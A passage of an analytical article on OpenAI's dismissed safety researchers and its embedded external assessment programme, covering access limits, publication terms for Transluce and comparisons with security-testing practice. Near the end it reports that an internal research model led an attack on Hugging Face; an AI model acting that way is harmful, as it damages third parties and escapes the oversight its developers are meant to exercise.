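The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has given few facts that anyone could check, and the researchers have an interest in defending themselves. They may have broken a rule, and their dismissal may also have made colleagues afraid to talk to outsiders. The researchers ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations, which would be useful whoever is right. In computer security, rules of engagement already protect outside testers by recording what they may do. The same agreement could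 state what the company's staff may tell testers.

### Who may publish?

Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or give outside auditors less access. OpenAI did not end that work, and in November 2026 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its safety work from inside the company.

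Assessors got less access than Altman had promised, though no public evidence shows that the dismissals were the reason. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it falls short of the promise.

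Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of its six-week study. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. It can also ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report. Transluce controls the rest of the text and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report.

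Some of these limits resemble ordinary practice in security. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Bug hunters accept similar delays. But Transluce is also not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was one of these internal models, so the public could not learn from such an assessment that a similar model was dangerous.
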